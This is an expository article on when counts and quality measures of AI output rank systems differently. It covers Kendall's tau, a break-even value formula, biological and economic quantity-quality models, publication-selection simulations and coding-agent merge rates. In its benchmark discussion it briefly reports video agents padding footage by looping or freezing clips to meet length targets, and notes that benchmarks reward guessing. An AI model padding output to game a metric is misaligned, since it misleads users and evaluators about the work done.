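# Quantity and quality measures of AI output, and when they rank systems differently

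## Counting outputs, judging outputs, and comparing two rankings

People choosing between AI systems can rank them by the quantity or the quality of their output, such as text, software, video or research papers. A quantity measure counts outputs, attempts, tasks or tokens (the units of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes), regardless of whether any of them are good. A quality measure records how good the outputs are, for instance the share that a reviewer accepts, the share that is correct, or an average grade. Counting is quick and easy, while judging takes time and judges disagree, so often only a count is available. The two kinds of measure can rank the same systems differently, and someone who has seen only one ranking may pick the wrong system.

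### From tokens to use

Suppose a coding agent runs for a week. It consumes 50 million tokens, writes 20,000 lines of code and submits 100 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project, which its maintainers either merge or reject). The maintainers merge 30, and three of those fix something users had complained about. Each of these numbers could be used to describe how much the agent did, but none of them predicts the next one very well. Tokens are an input because they measure what the work used up, as hours on a timesheet do. Lines and pull requests measure activity. The 30 merged changes are accepted output, the number of outputs that pass a stated quality test, which equals the total count times the acceptance rate. The three fixes come closest to measuring value in use, which nobody can determine from the agent's logs.

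A count of accepted output already involves judging, so it depends heavily on the test for acceptance. *VAHBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents turn a written brief into a short drama series. An agent can stretch a video to any length by looping a clip or freezing a frame, so the benchmark's completeness score credits only genuine footage and treats padding as an error. An agent that delivers 40 genuine seconds of a 60-second episode has an error of 0.33; if it pads the same footage to 59 seconds, the error rises to 0.49. The test is narrow, since a character's face can change from one shot to the next without lowering completeness. A separate quality score covers that kind of defect.

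"Quality" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the average, best or worst output in a batch. The average is the right measure when someone will use every output. GroupEval, a scoring method in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026), uses the average. A judge grades every text in a group, empty and corrupted texts get zero, and the mean includes those zeros. The method scores variety separately, because eight paraphrases of one text count as eight outputs but add almost nothing to each other.

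The best item matters most when a user can easily identify it, as with a mathematical proof that software can verify. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^N. A system that makes ten attempts with a 30% success rate has a 97% chance of at least one success, while a system that makes two attempts with a 70% success rate has a 91% chance. The chance that all attempts succeed is q^N, which is below one in 100,000 for the first system and 49% for the second. The first system therefore ranks higher on the chance of at least one success but lower on the chance that every attempt succeeds, which matters more to a user who needs nearly every attempt to succeed.

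A system with a high average score can also do very badly on one task. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI tools in regulated firms, reports that one open-weights model (a model whose parameters anyone can download) scored 0.927 over all the workflows, against 0.959 for a closed frontier model. On reconciliation, which means checking whether a statement balances and by how much it is off, the open-weights model scored 0.319 and the closed model 0.972. The open-weights model did about as well as a coin toss on whether the statement balanced, and it gave the right discrepancy far less than half the time.

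### Rank reversal and Kendall's tau

A rank reversal occurs when two systems stand in one order on one measure and in the opposite order on another. For a longer list of systems, Kendall's tau summarises the agreement between two rankings by going through every pair:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

Among n systems there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Tau is 1 when the two rankings are the same, 0 when as many pairs disagree as agree, and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Five systems make ten pairs, so three reversals give a tau of (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. If there are no ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau)/2, which is often easier to interpret. At a tau of 0.4, the two measures disagree about which system is better for 30% of pairs.

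The agreement was much worse in VAHBench. Zhang and colleagues compared systems that ran the same language model on the same brief, left out ties, and found that completeness and quality disagreed about the order of 55.7% of the pairs. This gives a tau of about −0.11 over the pooled pairs, so the two measures were almost unrelated, and the agent that delivered more footage was slightly less likely to have the better footage. OpenAI's agent Codex averaged 0.616 on quality and 0.136 on completeness, while Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 0.513 and 0.814. The quality score covers basic defects, not artistic merit. Each configuration ran only once per brief, so the exact share could well change in a repeat.

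### The value of a batch of outputs

Neither ranking settles which system a person should want. That depends on what the outputs are worth. Take N outputs, of which a share q is good. Let v be the worth of a good output, c the harm that a bad one does, and r the cost of checking one output, all in the same unit. The value of the batch is then

V = N[qv − (1 − q)c − r]

The bracket is the value of an average output, and N multiplies it. Here c stands for the harm that remains given whatever checking takes place: the full damage if nobody catches the error, perhaps only a wasted afternoon if somebody does. When the bracket is positive, more output of the same quality raises the total. When it is negative, more output makes matters worse in proportion. Setting the bracket to zero gives q(v + c) = c + r, and hence the break-even quality

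q* = (c + r)/(v + c)

When the share of good outputs is below q*, more output lowers total value. If bad outputs are harmless and checking is free, q* is zero and only the number of good outputs matters. If a bad output does as much harm as a good one does good, q* is 0.5, and a checking cost of one fifth of v raises it to 0.6. If checking an output costs more than a good output is worth, q* exceeds 1 and even a flawless system is not worth checking.

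*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces this idea to the logician C. S. Peirce, who scored a method of prediction by the profit on its true positives minus the loss on its false positives, divided by the number of cases. Medical statisticians use a measure derived from his formula, called net benefit, and often express the harm of a false positive through a risk threshold instead of stating it directly. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

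The same conversion works for AI tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes telling a model in advance that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Here v = 1, r = 0 and c = t/(1 − t), so the break-even quality is t, and answering raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. Requiring 90% confidence therefore means deducting 9 points per error.

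### Two systems compared

System A makes 100 outputs, of which 30% are good. System B makes 40, of which 70% are good. A produces more outputs and more good outputs (30 to 28), but B has the higher rate of good outputs. If a good output is worth v = 1, a bad one subtracts c, and checking uses no resources, A is worth 30 − 70c and B is worth 28 − 12c. B is therefore worth more than A when c exceeds 2/58, or about 0.034.

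| Harm of a bad output (c) | Break-even quality (q*) | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 23 | 26.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | −5 | 22 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −40 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −180 | −8 |

The threshold is low because A makes 60 more outputs than B but only 2 more good ones. That makes 3.3% of the extra outputs good, so they stop being worth having once c reaches 0.034, whereas A as a whole stays worth having until c reaches 0.43. Whether to switch to a more prolific system depends on the quality of the additional outputs, which can be far below the system's average.

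A test of factual knowledge provides a real example of such a pair. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 questions to 36 models, told them that declining was better than answering wrongly, and scored each model by its right answers minus its wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions. This is the value formula per question asked, with v and c both equal to 1 and nothing subtracted for checking. At the launch in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, level with xAI's Grok 4 at the top, and Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly. On the combined score, Claude led with 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and finished fourth. The published error rates imply that GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of the questions and Claude on about 31%, which puts GPT-5 near −10. By answering more often, GPT-5 gave roughly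 3 more right answers per hundred questions than Claude and 18 more wrong ones, so it comes out ahead only if a wrong answer subtracts less than about a sixth of what a right one adds.

The penalty of 1 is arbitrary, and usually nobody knows c. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* concedes that profit and loss are impossible to measure in most applications, and Kalai and colleagues point out that if the test does not state its threshold, no single model is best in general unless it is always right. The sensible response is to publish the value of c at which the ranking reverses and let readers compare it with their own estimates. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, does this for AI assistance at work by dividing the minutes a tool saves per task by the extra defects per task that get past the worker. Suppose a tool makes each task 18 minutes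 shorter, but the worker misses three more defects in every hundred tasks. The tool then saves time overall if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to fix. Few managers could say exactly how long a defect takes to fix, but most could say whether it takes more or less than ten hours.

### When the count can mislead

When one system is at least as good as another on both count and quality, the two measures don't rank the systems in opposite orders, and accepted output follows the same order. Value can reverse that order if quality is low enough. With c = 1 and free checking, 100 outputs at 40% good are worth −20 and 40 outputs at 35% good are worth −12, so the system that leads on both measures does more damage. A lead on both measures reliably indicates higher value only when the leader's quality is above q*.

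When the two measures favor different systems, six conditions determine how misleading the count can be. The most obvious is that failures are serious, which raises c, and the table shows roughly how small an increase is enough to make the count misleading. Test designers often treat failures as harmless. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed, nine mark answers simply as right or wrong, so an error scores no worse than a blank and a model loses nothing by guessing.

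The effort of checking enters the formula through r, which is treated as fixed but seldom is. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this effort as rising with the depth of the check. A quick look catches the obvious errors, but the rest require independent recomputation or an expert, and the worker must then redo anything found to be wrong. A user also can't stop checking just because a system seems good. In Lijo's example, an existing defect takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it slips through. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective, and a user would have to check 352 drafts without finding a defect to be 95% confident that the rate is below that.

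Outputs also need people to do something with them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes the point that this follow-up work grows with the number of accepted outputs however accurate they are, and that the people who answer for the results have limited capacity. Scarce complementary work of this sort can overturn a count even when errors are harmless. If the staff can deal with only 40 outputs and take them as they come, they get 12 good ones from system A and 28 from system B. A keeps its lead only if they can get through at least 94. (How to divide a fixed budget between number and quality is an old problem in biology and economics.)

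The ranking by count can be the better one when a few outputs hold most of the value. The formula values every good output equally, which is reasonable for invoices but much less so for research papers. Suppose one of A's 30 good outputs is worth 50 and everything else stays the same. A's good outputs are then worth 79 in total against B's 28, and each bad output must subtract about 0.88 before B takes the lead, up from 0.034. A's advantage then depends largely on whether producing more outputs really yields the rare valuable one, and on whether anybody can find it among the other 99.

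Unequal task difficulty undermines the comparison at an earlier step, because q depends on both the system and the tasks. A system that attempts only easy tasks will have a good acceptance rate. Even when systems attempt the same tasks, the choice of tasks can change their ranking. In VAHBench, the agent Hermes running GLM-5.2 beat Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 by 52.7 to 45.2 on the shortest brief, but lost by 39.9 to 51.8 over all five briefs. These are total scores that include both completeness and quality.

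The last condition is that the measure is used as a target. According to Goodhart's law, it then stops being a good measure. The VAHBench briefs set a target length for each episode. On the longest brief, six episodes of five minutes each, Hermes planned 97 clips and marked 62 of them for looping or extension.

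## Models of the trade-off from biology and economics

A producer with fixed resources can make many outputs with little put into each, or fewer with more put into each, so the number it makes depends on that choice as well as on its skill. Biologists study this choice in seeds and eggs, and economists study it in family size. A more recent model of laboratories that compete to publish doesn't assume that anyone makes the choice. In that model, the laboratories with the most publications train the next generation, and their methods spread.

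### The size and number of offspring

The biologists Christopher Smith and Stephen Fretwell published the standard model of offspring size in 1974. A parent has resources M and gives each offspring the same amount s, so it can make M/s of them. An offspring of size s survives with chance f(s), which rises with size and eventually levels off. The expected number of survivors is

survivors = (M/s) × f(s)

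Larger offspring survive more often, but the parent can afford fewer of them. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the best size:

f′(s) = f(s)/s

The left side is the extra survival from giving one more unit to an offspring that already has s. The right side is the average survival per unit, which is what the parent gets by putting that unit into additional offspring of the same size. The parent should make fewer, larger offspring if the left side is greater, and more, smaller ones if the right side is greater.

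The same answer can be found graphically. On a plot of survival against size, a straight line from the origin to any point on the curve has slope f(s)/s, the survival per unit of resource. The best size is the point where the steepest such line touches the curve. This works only if very small offspring do badly, for instance because anything below a minimum size dies. If survival rose steeply from zero and then flattened, the parent would do best with an unlimited number of tiny offspring.

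The best offspring size does not depend on M, the parent's resources. A parent with twice the resources makes twice as many offspring, of the same size and with the same chance of survival. So if two producers face the same curve and both maximise survivors, the one with the higher count has the larger budget, and the count correctly ranks the two by number of survivors. The count becomes unreliable when the producers face different curves or have different goals.

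### An illustration with a budget of 120 units

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a producer has 120 units of resources to divide among its outputs. An output of size s succeeds with probability f(s) = 1 − exp(−(s − 1)/2) for s ≥ 1. The first unit of each output goes to set-up and adds nothing to its chance of success, so an output of one unit or less always fails.

| Size of each output | Outputs | Success rate | Successes | Net value if a failure costs half a success |
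|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 39% | 23.6 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 40 | 63% | 25.3 | 17.9 |
| 5 | 24 | 86% | 20.8 | 19.1 |

Size 2 ranks first by count, size 3 by number of successes, and size 5 by both success rate and net value, although skill and budget are the same in every row. Count and success rate put the three sizes in opposite orders (Kendall's tau of −1). Counting only successes doesn't solve the problem, because it ranks two of the three pairs differently from net value. Size 5 has a higher net value than size 3 when each failure subtracts more than about 0.4 of the value of a success.

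A producer that can choose any size would get the most successes at a size of about 2.7, where it makes 44 outputs and 58% succeed, giving 25.4 successes. If failures do harm, the best size is larger. Under the value formula with free checking, the line in the drawing then starts at the break-even quality q* on the vertical axis instead of at the origin. If a failure does half as much harm as a success does good, q* is one third and the best size is about 4. The producer then makes 30 outputs, of which 78% succeed. It has about 2 fewer successes and about 12 fewer failures than at size 2.7.

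### Where the offspring model holds

The model assumes a fixed amount of a single resource, a known survival curve and equal shares for all offspring. Fox and Czesak (2000) reviewed the evidence from insects, spiders and their relatives in *Evolutionary Ecology of Progeny Size in Arthropods*. They found support for the assumption that young with more resources do better and for the trade-off between size and number, although the trade-off was less apparent under some conditions.

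Comparisons between species are more difficult because species differ in the resources they have for reproduction. *The offspring-size/clutch-size trade-off in mammals* (2006) notes that thirty years of such comparisons often failed to show the predicted inverse relation. In mammals, the relation appears after correcting for the greater resources of larger bodies. The same problem affects any comparison of producers with unequal resources, because the one with more can lead on both number and quality, which hides the trade-off each faces.

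The result that the best offspring size is independent of the budget also fails easily. *Multiple resources and the optimal balance between size and number of offspring* (1988) extends the model to seeds that need both carbon and nitrogen, and the best allocation then depends on how much of each the plant has. Simons (2007) argues in *Selection for increased allocation to offspring number under environmental unpredictability* that unpredictable conditions favour more offspring than the classic balance implies. A producer that doesn't know its quality curve therefore can't use it to find the best size, and a high count may be a sensible response to uncertainty.

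### When the work gets faster

Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, apply a similar tangent argument to scientists who use AI. They borrow it from foraging theory, which deals with how long an animal should stay in one patch of food before moving to the next. In their model, a researcher spends a fixed time on discovery, learns how valuable the project is, then either drops it or develops it into a paper. Development begins with required work, such as making figures and formatting the manuscript, which produces no benefit until it is complete. Optional work, such as follow-up experiments, then improves the paper with diminishing returns.

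The researcher maximises the value produced per unit of time over many projects. This long-run rate, λ, is also the opportunity cost of time, because time spent on one paper cannot be spent on the next. The best policy is to keep improving a paper until the gain per unit of time falls to λ, and to drop any project whose value is below a threshold.

Duede and colleagues assume that language models save time without adding errors and at negligible financial cost, which separates the effect of speed from that of mistakes. Faster discovery raises λ. Researchers then drop more projects, since finding another takes less time, and develop the rest less thoroughly. Faster required work also raises λ and makes papers less thorough, but it lowers the threshold, so researchers also publish weaker projects. Only faster optional work makes papers more thorough, and it can raise or lower the threshold.

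The 120-unit example shows how this could change a ranking. Suppose a new tool halves the set-up for each output from 1 unit to 0.5, and the producer still maximises successes. The best size falls from 2.7 to 1.8. Outputs rise from 44 to 68 and successes from 25.4 to 31.9, but the success rate drops from 58% to 47%. If each failure does harm to others equal to half the value of a success, net value falls from 16.1 to 13.8. The tool itself is an improvement, but net value falls because the producer maximises successes and ignores the harm from failures.

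Duede and colleagues assume that the rules of journals and employers stay fixed, which they defend as reasonable over a short period. A journal that started rejecting less thorough papers would change the researcher's best policy. Their argument also depends on researchers having other projects worth moving on to, because those projects make researchers' time more valuable.

### The number and quality of children

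In the offspring model a larger budget raises the count and leaves quality alone. Family data often show something different, with fewer children in families that invest more in each. Becker and Lewis (1974), in *Interaction between Quantity and Quality of Children*, which first appeared in 1973, explain this through the family's budget:

I = nqπ + yπ_y

Here I is income, n is the number of children, q is the quality of each child, and y is everything else the family consumes. (This q is a level of provision, whereas q in the value formula is the share of good outputs.) π is the price of one unit of quality for one child, and π_y is the price of other consumption. Parents choose n, q and y to suit their tastes.

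The shadow price of something is the cost of one more unit of it with everything else held constant. Because the model multiplies the number of children (n) by their quality (q), the shadow price is qπ for the number of children and nπ for quality, so each becomes more expensive as the other rises. Suppose parents spend $10,000 a year on each of three children. A fourth child would cost another $10,000 a year. Raising spending to $15,000 per child would cost an extra $15,000 a year for the three children, and a fourth child would then cost $15,000 a year.

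Suppose the parents' income rises and, at unchanged shadow prices, they would want the same number of children but would provide more for each. They raise q, which makes an additional child more expensive, so they shift their spending toward quality and other consumption and have fewer children. Their tastes haven't changed, but an observer who looked only at family size might conclude that richer parents care less about having children.

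Becker and Lewis also show how much smaller observed responses to income can be than the underlying ones. An income elasticity is the percentage change in demand for a 1% rise in income. If the shadow prices stayed constant, the elasticities for number, quality and other consumption would average 1, weighted by their shares of spending at those prices. When the shadow prices rise with income, the observed elasticities average only I/(I + nqπ), where I is income and nqπ is spending on children. For a family that spends a third of its income on children, this average is 0.75.

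Economists before Becker and Lewis had explained the pattern by assuming that the number and quality of children are unusually good substitutes, or by making other special assumptions about tastes. Becker and Lewis don't need these assumptions. But to explain why families are smaller at higher incomes, they do need to assume that the desire for quality grows faster with income than the desire for number, which they call plausible.

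A fuller version of the budget adds costs that depend on only one of the two:

I = nπ_n + nqπ + qπ_q + yπ_y

The term nπ_n covers costs that each child brings at any level of quality, such as maternity care. The term qπ_q covers costs of quality that don't depend on number, such as clothes that one child hands down to another. A change in either can lead parents to adjust both number and quality. Better contraception raises the cost of an additional child relative to avoiding one, so parents have fewer. Raising quality costs less with fewer children, so they raise it, which makes an additional child more expensive still. Quality can therefore rise a good deal even though the original change affected only number.

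Becker and Lewis remark that most of their analysis applies equally to cars, houses and publications. A research group could therefore respond to a larger budget by publishing fewer, better papers, and a count of its papers would then rank it lower.

The model assumes that parents can buy quality at a steady price and give every child the same amount. In practice, inherited ability and luck also affect how children turn out. Collins, in *A model of the quantity-quality trade-off*, points to evidence that another sibling lowers a child's quality only slightly, and suggests that the trade-off is between the number of children and investment in their quality. The distinction matters when someone measures quality by spending per output, because spending can fall a lot before the output gets noticeably worse.

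### Laboratories that spread by publishing

Parents live with the consequences of their choice, whereas a hiring committee that counts papers may never find out which of them were wrong. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulate what happens when such committees decide whose methods survive. Their 100 laboratories never cheat and never adjust their methods to get ahead. Each has three traits, which new laboratories inherit:

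- Power, W, is the chance that the laboratory gets a positive result when its hypothesis is true. It covers the whole process of investigation as well as the statistical test.
- Effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and measures the care that goes into avoiding false positives.
- The replication rate, r, is the share of studies that repeat a published result instead of testing a new hypothesis.

A laboratory starts a study in a given time step with probability h(e) = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, so careful laboratories work more slowly. One new hypothesis in ten is true. A false hypothesis gives a positive result with probability

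α = W/(1 + (1 − W)e)

In the model, higher power produces more false positives unless effort also rises. A laboratory that declared every hypothesis true would never miss a true one, but its false-positive rate would be 100%. The model's journals accept every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

After each round of studies, the program draws ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest of them. It then draws another ten and copies the one with the highest accumulated pay-off, which depends mainly on publications. The copy inherits its parent's traits, with occasional small random changes. Smaldino and McElreath ran this for a million time steps, 50 times for each set of conditions.

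They first left out replication, held effort constant and let power change. Power and the false-positive rate both climbed to 1, so every study gave a positive result. They considered this unrealistic, since no research group could get away with methods that support every hypothesis. Institutions can measure some aspects of power, however, and might keep it fairly high that way. To represent this, Smaldino and McElreath fixed power at 0.8 and let effort change instead. Effort collapsed, and false findings came to dominate the literature. The equations show why. They imply the following output per 1,000 time steps for a laboratory with a power of 0.8 that does no replications:

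| Effort | False-positive rate | True findings | False findings | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (the starting value) | 5% | 50 | 28 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 61 | 138 | 69% |
| 1 (the minimum) | 67% | 80 | 600 | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the careful one. It also makes more true discoveries, because it works faster with the same statistical power. A committee that could identify every true finding and counted only those would still choose the careless laboratory. The careful one is worth more only if a false finding destroys more than about a twentieth of the value that a true one adds. That seems likely in medicine, where other people act on the results, but it's less obvious in a field where people confirm findings before using them.

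*Reproducibility of science* (Eisner, 2018) quotes a separate model with a similar result, in which researchers deliberately maximise their career success. They run small studies with 10–40% statistical power, and half of the studies they publish reach wrong conclusions.

### What replication prevents

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories' effort fell to its lowest level even under conditions favourable to replication. Replication should hurt careless laboratories, since their findings fail more often when others repeat them. Journals published every replication, and a replication earned half as much as a new finding. A laboratory gained 0.1 when a replication confirmed its result and lost 100 when one failed to. Laboratories began by devoting 1% of their studies to replication, and this rate could change through inheritance.

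The published account of that experiment contained a mistake. Smaldino and McElreath had reported that the replication rate rose slowly to about 8%. When Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the model from its written description in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, the rate climbed to nearly 100% after about 730,000 steps and then fell again. The original program had used each laboratory's starting rate throughout, so changes in the rate had no effect on behaviour.

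The corrected result makes sense given the rewards. At first, a replication always earns 0.5, while a new study by a careful laboratory has only a 12.5% chance of earning 1. Laboratories that mostly replicate therefore spread, and the quick and careless ones among them spread fastest. Once effort is low enough, tests of new hypotheses usually give positive results and have a higher expected reward than replications. Effort declines throughout, so the original conclusion still holds. Journals rewarded replications regardless of quality, so the replication boom was also a case of rewarding quantity.

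Smaldino and McElreath also tried imposing replication. When 25% or 50% of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum. To find out why, they compared careful and careless laboratories without inheritance. With enough replication, the careful laboratories earned more on average, but the highest earners were still careless ones whose false findings nobody had happened to test. Since the program copies the best of ten laboratories, carelessness can spread even when it earns the typical laboratory less.

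### When careful laboratories survive

In the original model, effort only prevents false positives. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) lets effort also improve the choice of hypotheses, for instance through theory or closer reading of earlier work. A laboratory at minimum effort picks true hypotheses 1% of the time, and more effort raises this toward 25%. Careful laboratories can now publish more, because more of the hypotheses they test are true.

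Under many conditions the model has two stable outcomes, one with high effort and few false positives and the other with minimum effort, and the one a field reaches depends on where it starts. The high-effort outcome requires that effort improve the hypotheses. When Stewart and Plotkin gave every laboratory a 25% chance of a true hypothesis regardless of effort, effort collapsed as before. Replication alone didn't restore good practice in their model either, but replication combined with theory could move a field from the bad outcome to the good one. Selection on counts therefore does less damage when working carefully also raises the count.

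Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, kept the pressure to publish in their model but changed the institutions around it. They dropped the assumption that careful work is slower, yet false positives still took over when funders rewarded long publication records, because false positives themselves add to the publication count. Awarding grants at random slowed the decline, but the final outcome was no better. Restricting the lottery to laboratories below a set false-positive rate worked much better. Excluding those with a rate of 30% or more cut the share of false findings by 60% in many cases, compared with a pure lottery.

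Better peer review and the publication of negative results helped much less unless funders also rewarded rigour. Reviewers had to be nearly perfect to make much difference, and even very good ones improved the published literature more than the laboratories' methods. The lottery's weakness is that a funder must estimate false-positive rates, which are hard to observe. With a 30% limit, though, the funder only has to recognise the worst laboratories, which is easier than ranking them all.

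Reviewers in these simulations have fixed habits. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) extends the approach to AI research, with reviewers who adapt to what authors submit. It examines when the reviewers' choices reinforce the authors' behaviour. It also uses the economic theory of incentives for people with several tasks to explain why authors might work on getting papers accepted and neglect difficult verification.

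### Longer publication lists without more papers

It is uncertain how well the laboratory model describes real science. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average study had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this didn't improve over the period despite repeated calls for larger samples. The figures show that a bad practice persisted, but not the decline that occurs in the simulations, and power may have stayed low for other reasons, such as the expense of recruiting more participants.

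Smaldino and McElreath also cite a rise in publications among newly hired evolutionary biologists at France's national research centre, from 12.5 each in 2005 to 22 in 2013. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, argues that figures like these could also come from more co-authorship, without anyone working faster or less carefully. If N researchers write P papers with an average of k authors, and authorship is spread evenly, each researcher can list P × k/N papers. For example, if a hundred researchers write a hundred papers between them, each can list two papers if every paper has two authors, and six if every paper has six.

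Leibel followed more than 200,000 early-career researchers at Western institutions in five science, engineering and health fields, mainly people who began publishing between 1996 and 2015 and stayed active for at least ten years. Recent cohorts appear on more papers and work in much larger teams. After dividing the credit for each paper among its authors, Leibel found that output per researcher was flat or falling in every field. This undercuts the common argument that longer publication lists prove researchers are cutting corners, but it is not direct evidence about quality, and care per paper could still have declined. A committee that compared the two generations by CV length would favour the younger one for working in larger teams.

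## Coding agents ranked by pull requests submitted and by pull requests accepted

GitHub, the main platform for sharing code, records every pull request and whether somebody merged it, so anyone comparing coding agents can quickly find out how much of their work was accepted. Researchers often compare agents using AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Cognition's Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, reports that the full release contains 930,292 pull requests in 116,211 projects. Many studies use a smaller subset from projects with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like.

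### Five agents in 489 Python projects

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) used AIDev to find popular Python projects, then collected their closed pull requests up to 20 November 2025. Agents submitted 9,428 of these, in 489 projects. The last column of the table comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences in how readily projects merge pull requests.

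| Agent | Submitted | Merged | Merge rate | Merge rate adjusted for project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6,057 | 5,451 | 90% | 73.5% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 512 | 38% | 43.0% |
| Copilot | 1,259 | 874 | 69% | 59.6% |
| Cursor | 541 | 291 | 54% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 166 | 76% | 84.3% |

Kendall's tau between submissions and the unadjusted merge rate is 0 because five of the ten pairs of agents are in the same order on both measures and the other five are reversed. Devin is second by submissions and last by merge rate, and Claude Code's ranks are the reverse. Codex is first on both measures, which accounts for four of the five pairs that agree. Among the other four agents, five of the six pairs are reversed and tau is −0.67.

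Ranking the agents by accepted (merged) pull requests gives almost the same order as ranking them by submissions (tau = 0.8), with only Devin and Copilot changing places. It agrees much less with ranking them by merge rate (tau = 0.2). The number merged is the number submitted times the merge rate, and submissions vary between agents by a factor of 28, while merge rates vary by a factor of only 2.4. The number of merged pull requests in these data is therefore mostly a measure of quantity.

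Suppose a merged pull request adds 1 to an agent's total and a rejected one subtracts c, for instance because it wastes a reviewer's time. Devin's total falls below Cursor's once c exceeds 0.37, and below Claude Code's once c exceeds 0.44. Copilot stays ahead of Claude Code until c reaches 2.1.

These totals measure what each agent contributed to the 489 projects, which depends heavily on how many people used it. Codex submitted pull requests in 274 of the projects and Claude Code in 50. A developer with ten bugs to fix will submit about ten pull requests whichever agent they choose, so the merge rate is more useful to them than the count, provided merge rates are comparable between agents.

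### What a merge records

Codex opens a pull request only after a person has approved the change, whereas Copilot opens drafts without approval, according to LogicStar's *Agents in the Wild*, a public tracker of pull requests by agents. Codex's users can therefore discard bad changes before anyone counts them. If they discarded more than 23% of its changes and Copilot's users discarded none, a smaller share of Codex's attempts than of Copilot's would be merged. GitHub's records don't show how many changes users discard. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) left Codex out because Codex's label doesn't show what the agent contributed to a fix. It found that projects had rejected 46% of the other four agents' bug fixes.

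Many merges also involve little visible review. In AIDev repositories with more than 100 stars, Russo found that 57.7% of the merged pull requests were open for six minutes or less. Only 39.7% of all the agents' pull requests received a review or comment from an account other than the author's. When a developer runs Codex, Cursor or Claude Code, the pull request appears under the developer's own account, and the developer may also have permission to merge it. The merge may then show only that one person was satisfied with their own agent's work.

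A rejection is also an ambiguous sign of code quality. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a manual study in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. Of these, only failing builds or tests are much evidence about the code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite another manual study, in which the agent had failed to do the task correctly in 35.7% of rejected pull requests.

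*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) includes only closed pull requests that somebody other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, in projects with permissive licences. This filter left 2,002 of the 21,799 Codex pull requests and moved Codex from first to third by count, behind Devin and Copilot. The acceptance rates were 77.9% for Codex, 74.5% for Cursor, 71.9% for Claude Code, 68.0% for Copilot and 61.6% for Devin. Tau between count and acceptance rate is −0.4 in this sample, so the two measures disagree more than they do in the Python data.

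The definition of merge rate can change the ranking. LogicStar divides merged pull requests by closed ones, because it considers an open one neither a success nor a failure. Cursor then ranks third of the five agents, with 83.7%. If the denominator also includes open pull requests, Cursor's rate is 55.0% and it ranks last, because about a third of its pull requests are still open. Codex and Claude Code rank first and second under both definitions.

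### Different projects and different tasks

A pull request's chance of being accepted depends considerably on the project that receives it. Russo used yes-or-no decisions to estimate an underlying tendency to reject, and found that about a quarter of the variation in this tendency lies between projects, after allowing for the agent, the type of task, the size of the change and some features of the project. Among projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, the variation between projects was 2.4 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's. Popular projects also seem to be stricter. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that projects with at least 500 stars merged 61% of agents' closed pull requests, compared with 77% in the Python data.

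The adjusted merge rates in the table account for such differences. Codex's rate falls from 90% to 73.5%, which suggests that many of its pull requests went to projects that accept most of what they receive. Claude Code has the highest adjusted rate, although its lead over Codex is not statistically significant. Tau between submissions and adjusted merge rates is −0.4, so the agreement that remained in the raw figures came partly from which projects people used Codex on.

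Task mix can distort comparisons of acceptance rates. Suppose projects accept 85% of agent A's documentation changes and 70% of its new features, compared with 80% and 65% for agent B. A has the higher rate on both. But if documentation makes up 10% of A's pull requests and 80% of B's, and the rest are new features, A's overall rate is 71.5% and B's is 77%.

Acceptance varies a lot by task. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used a program to sort pull requests by topic and found that agents worked mostly on documentation, software dependencies and tests. Projects merged most changes to dependencies and automated workflows, often more than 80%. They merged a smaller share of the changes that added language models to a product, evaluated models or implemented new functions. These differences narrowed in the last quarter of each project's period of agent use. The adjusted merge rates account for differences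 between projects but not between tasks.

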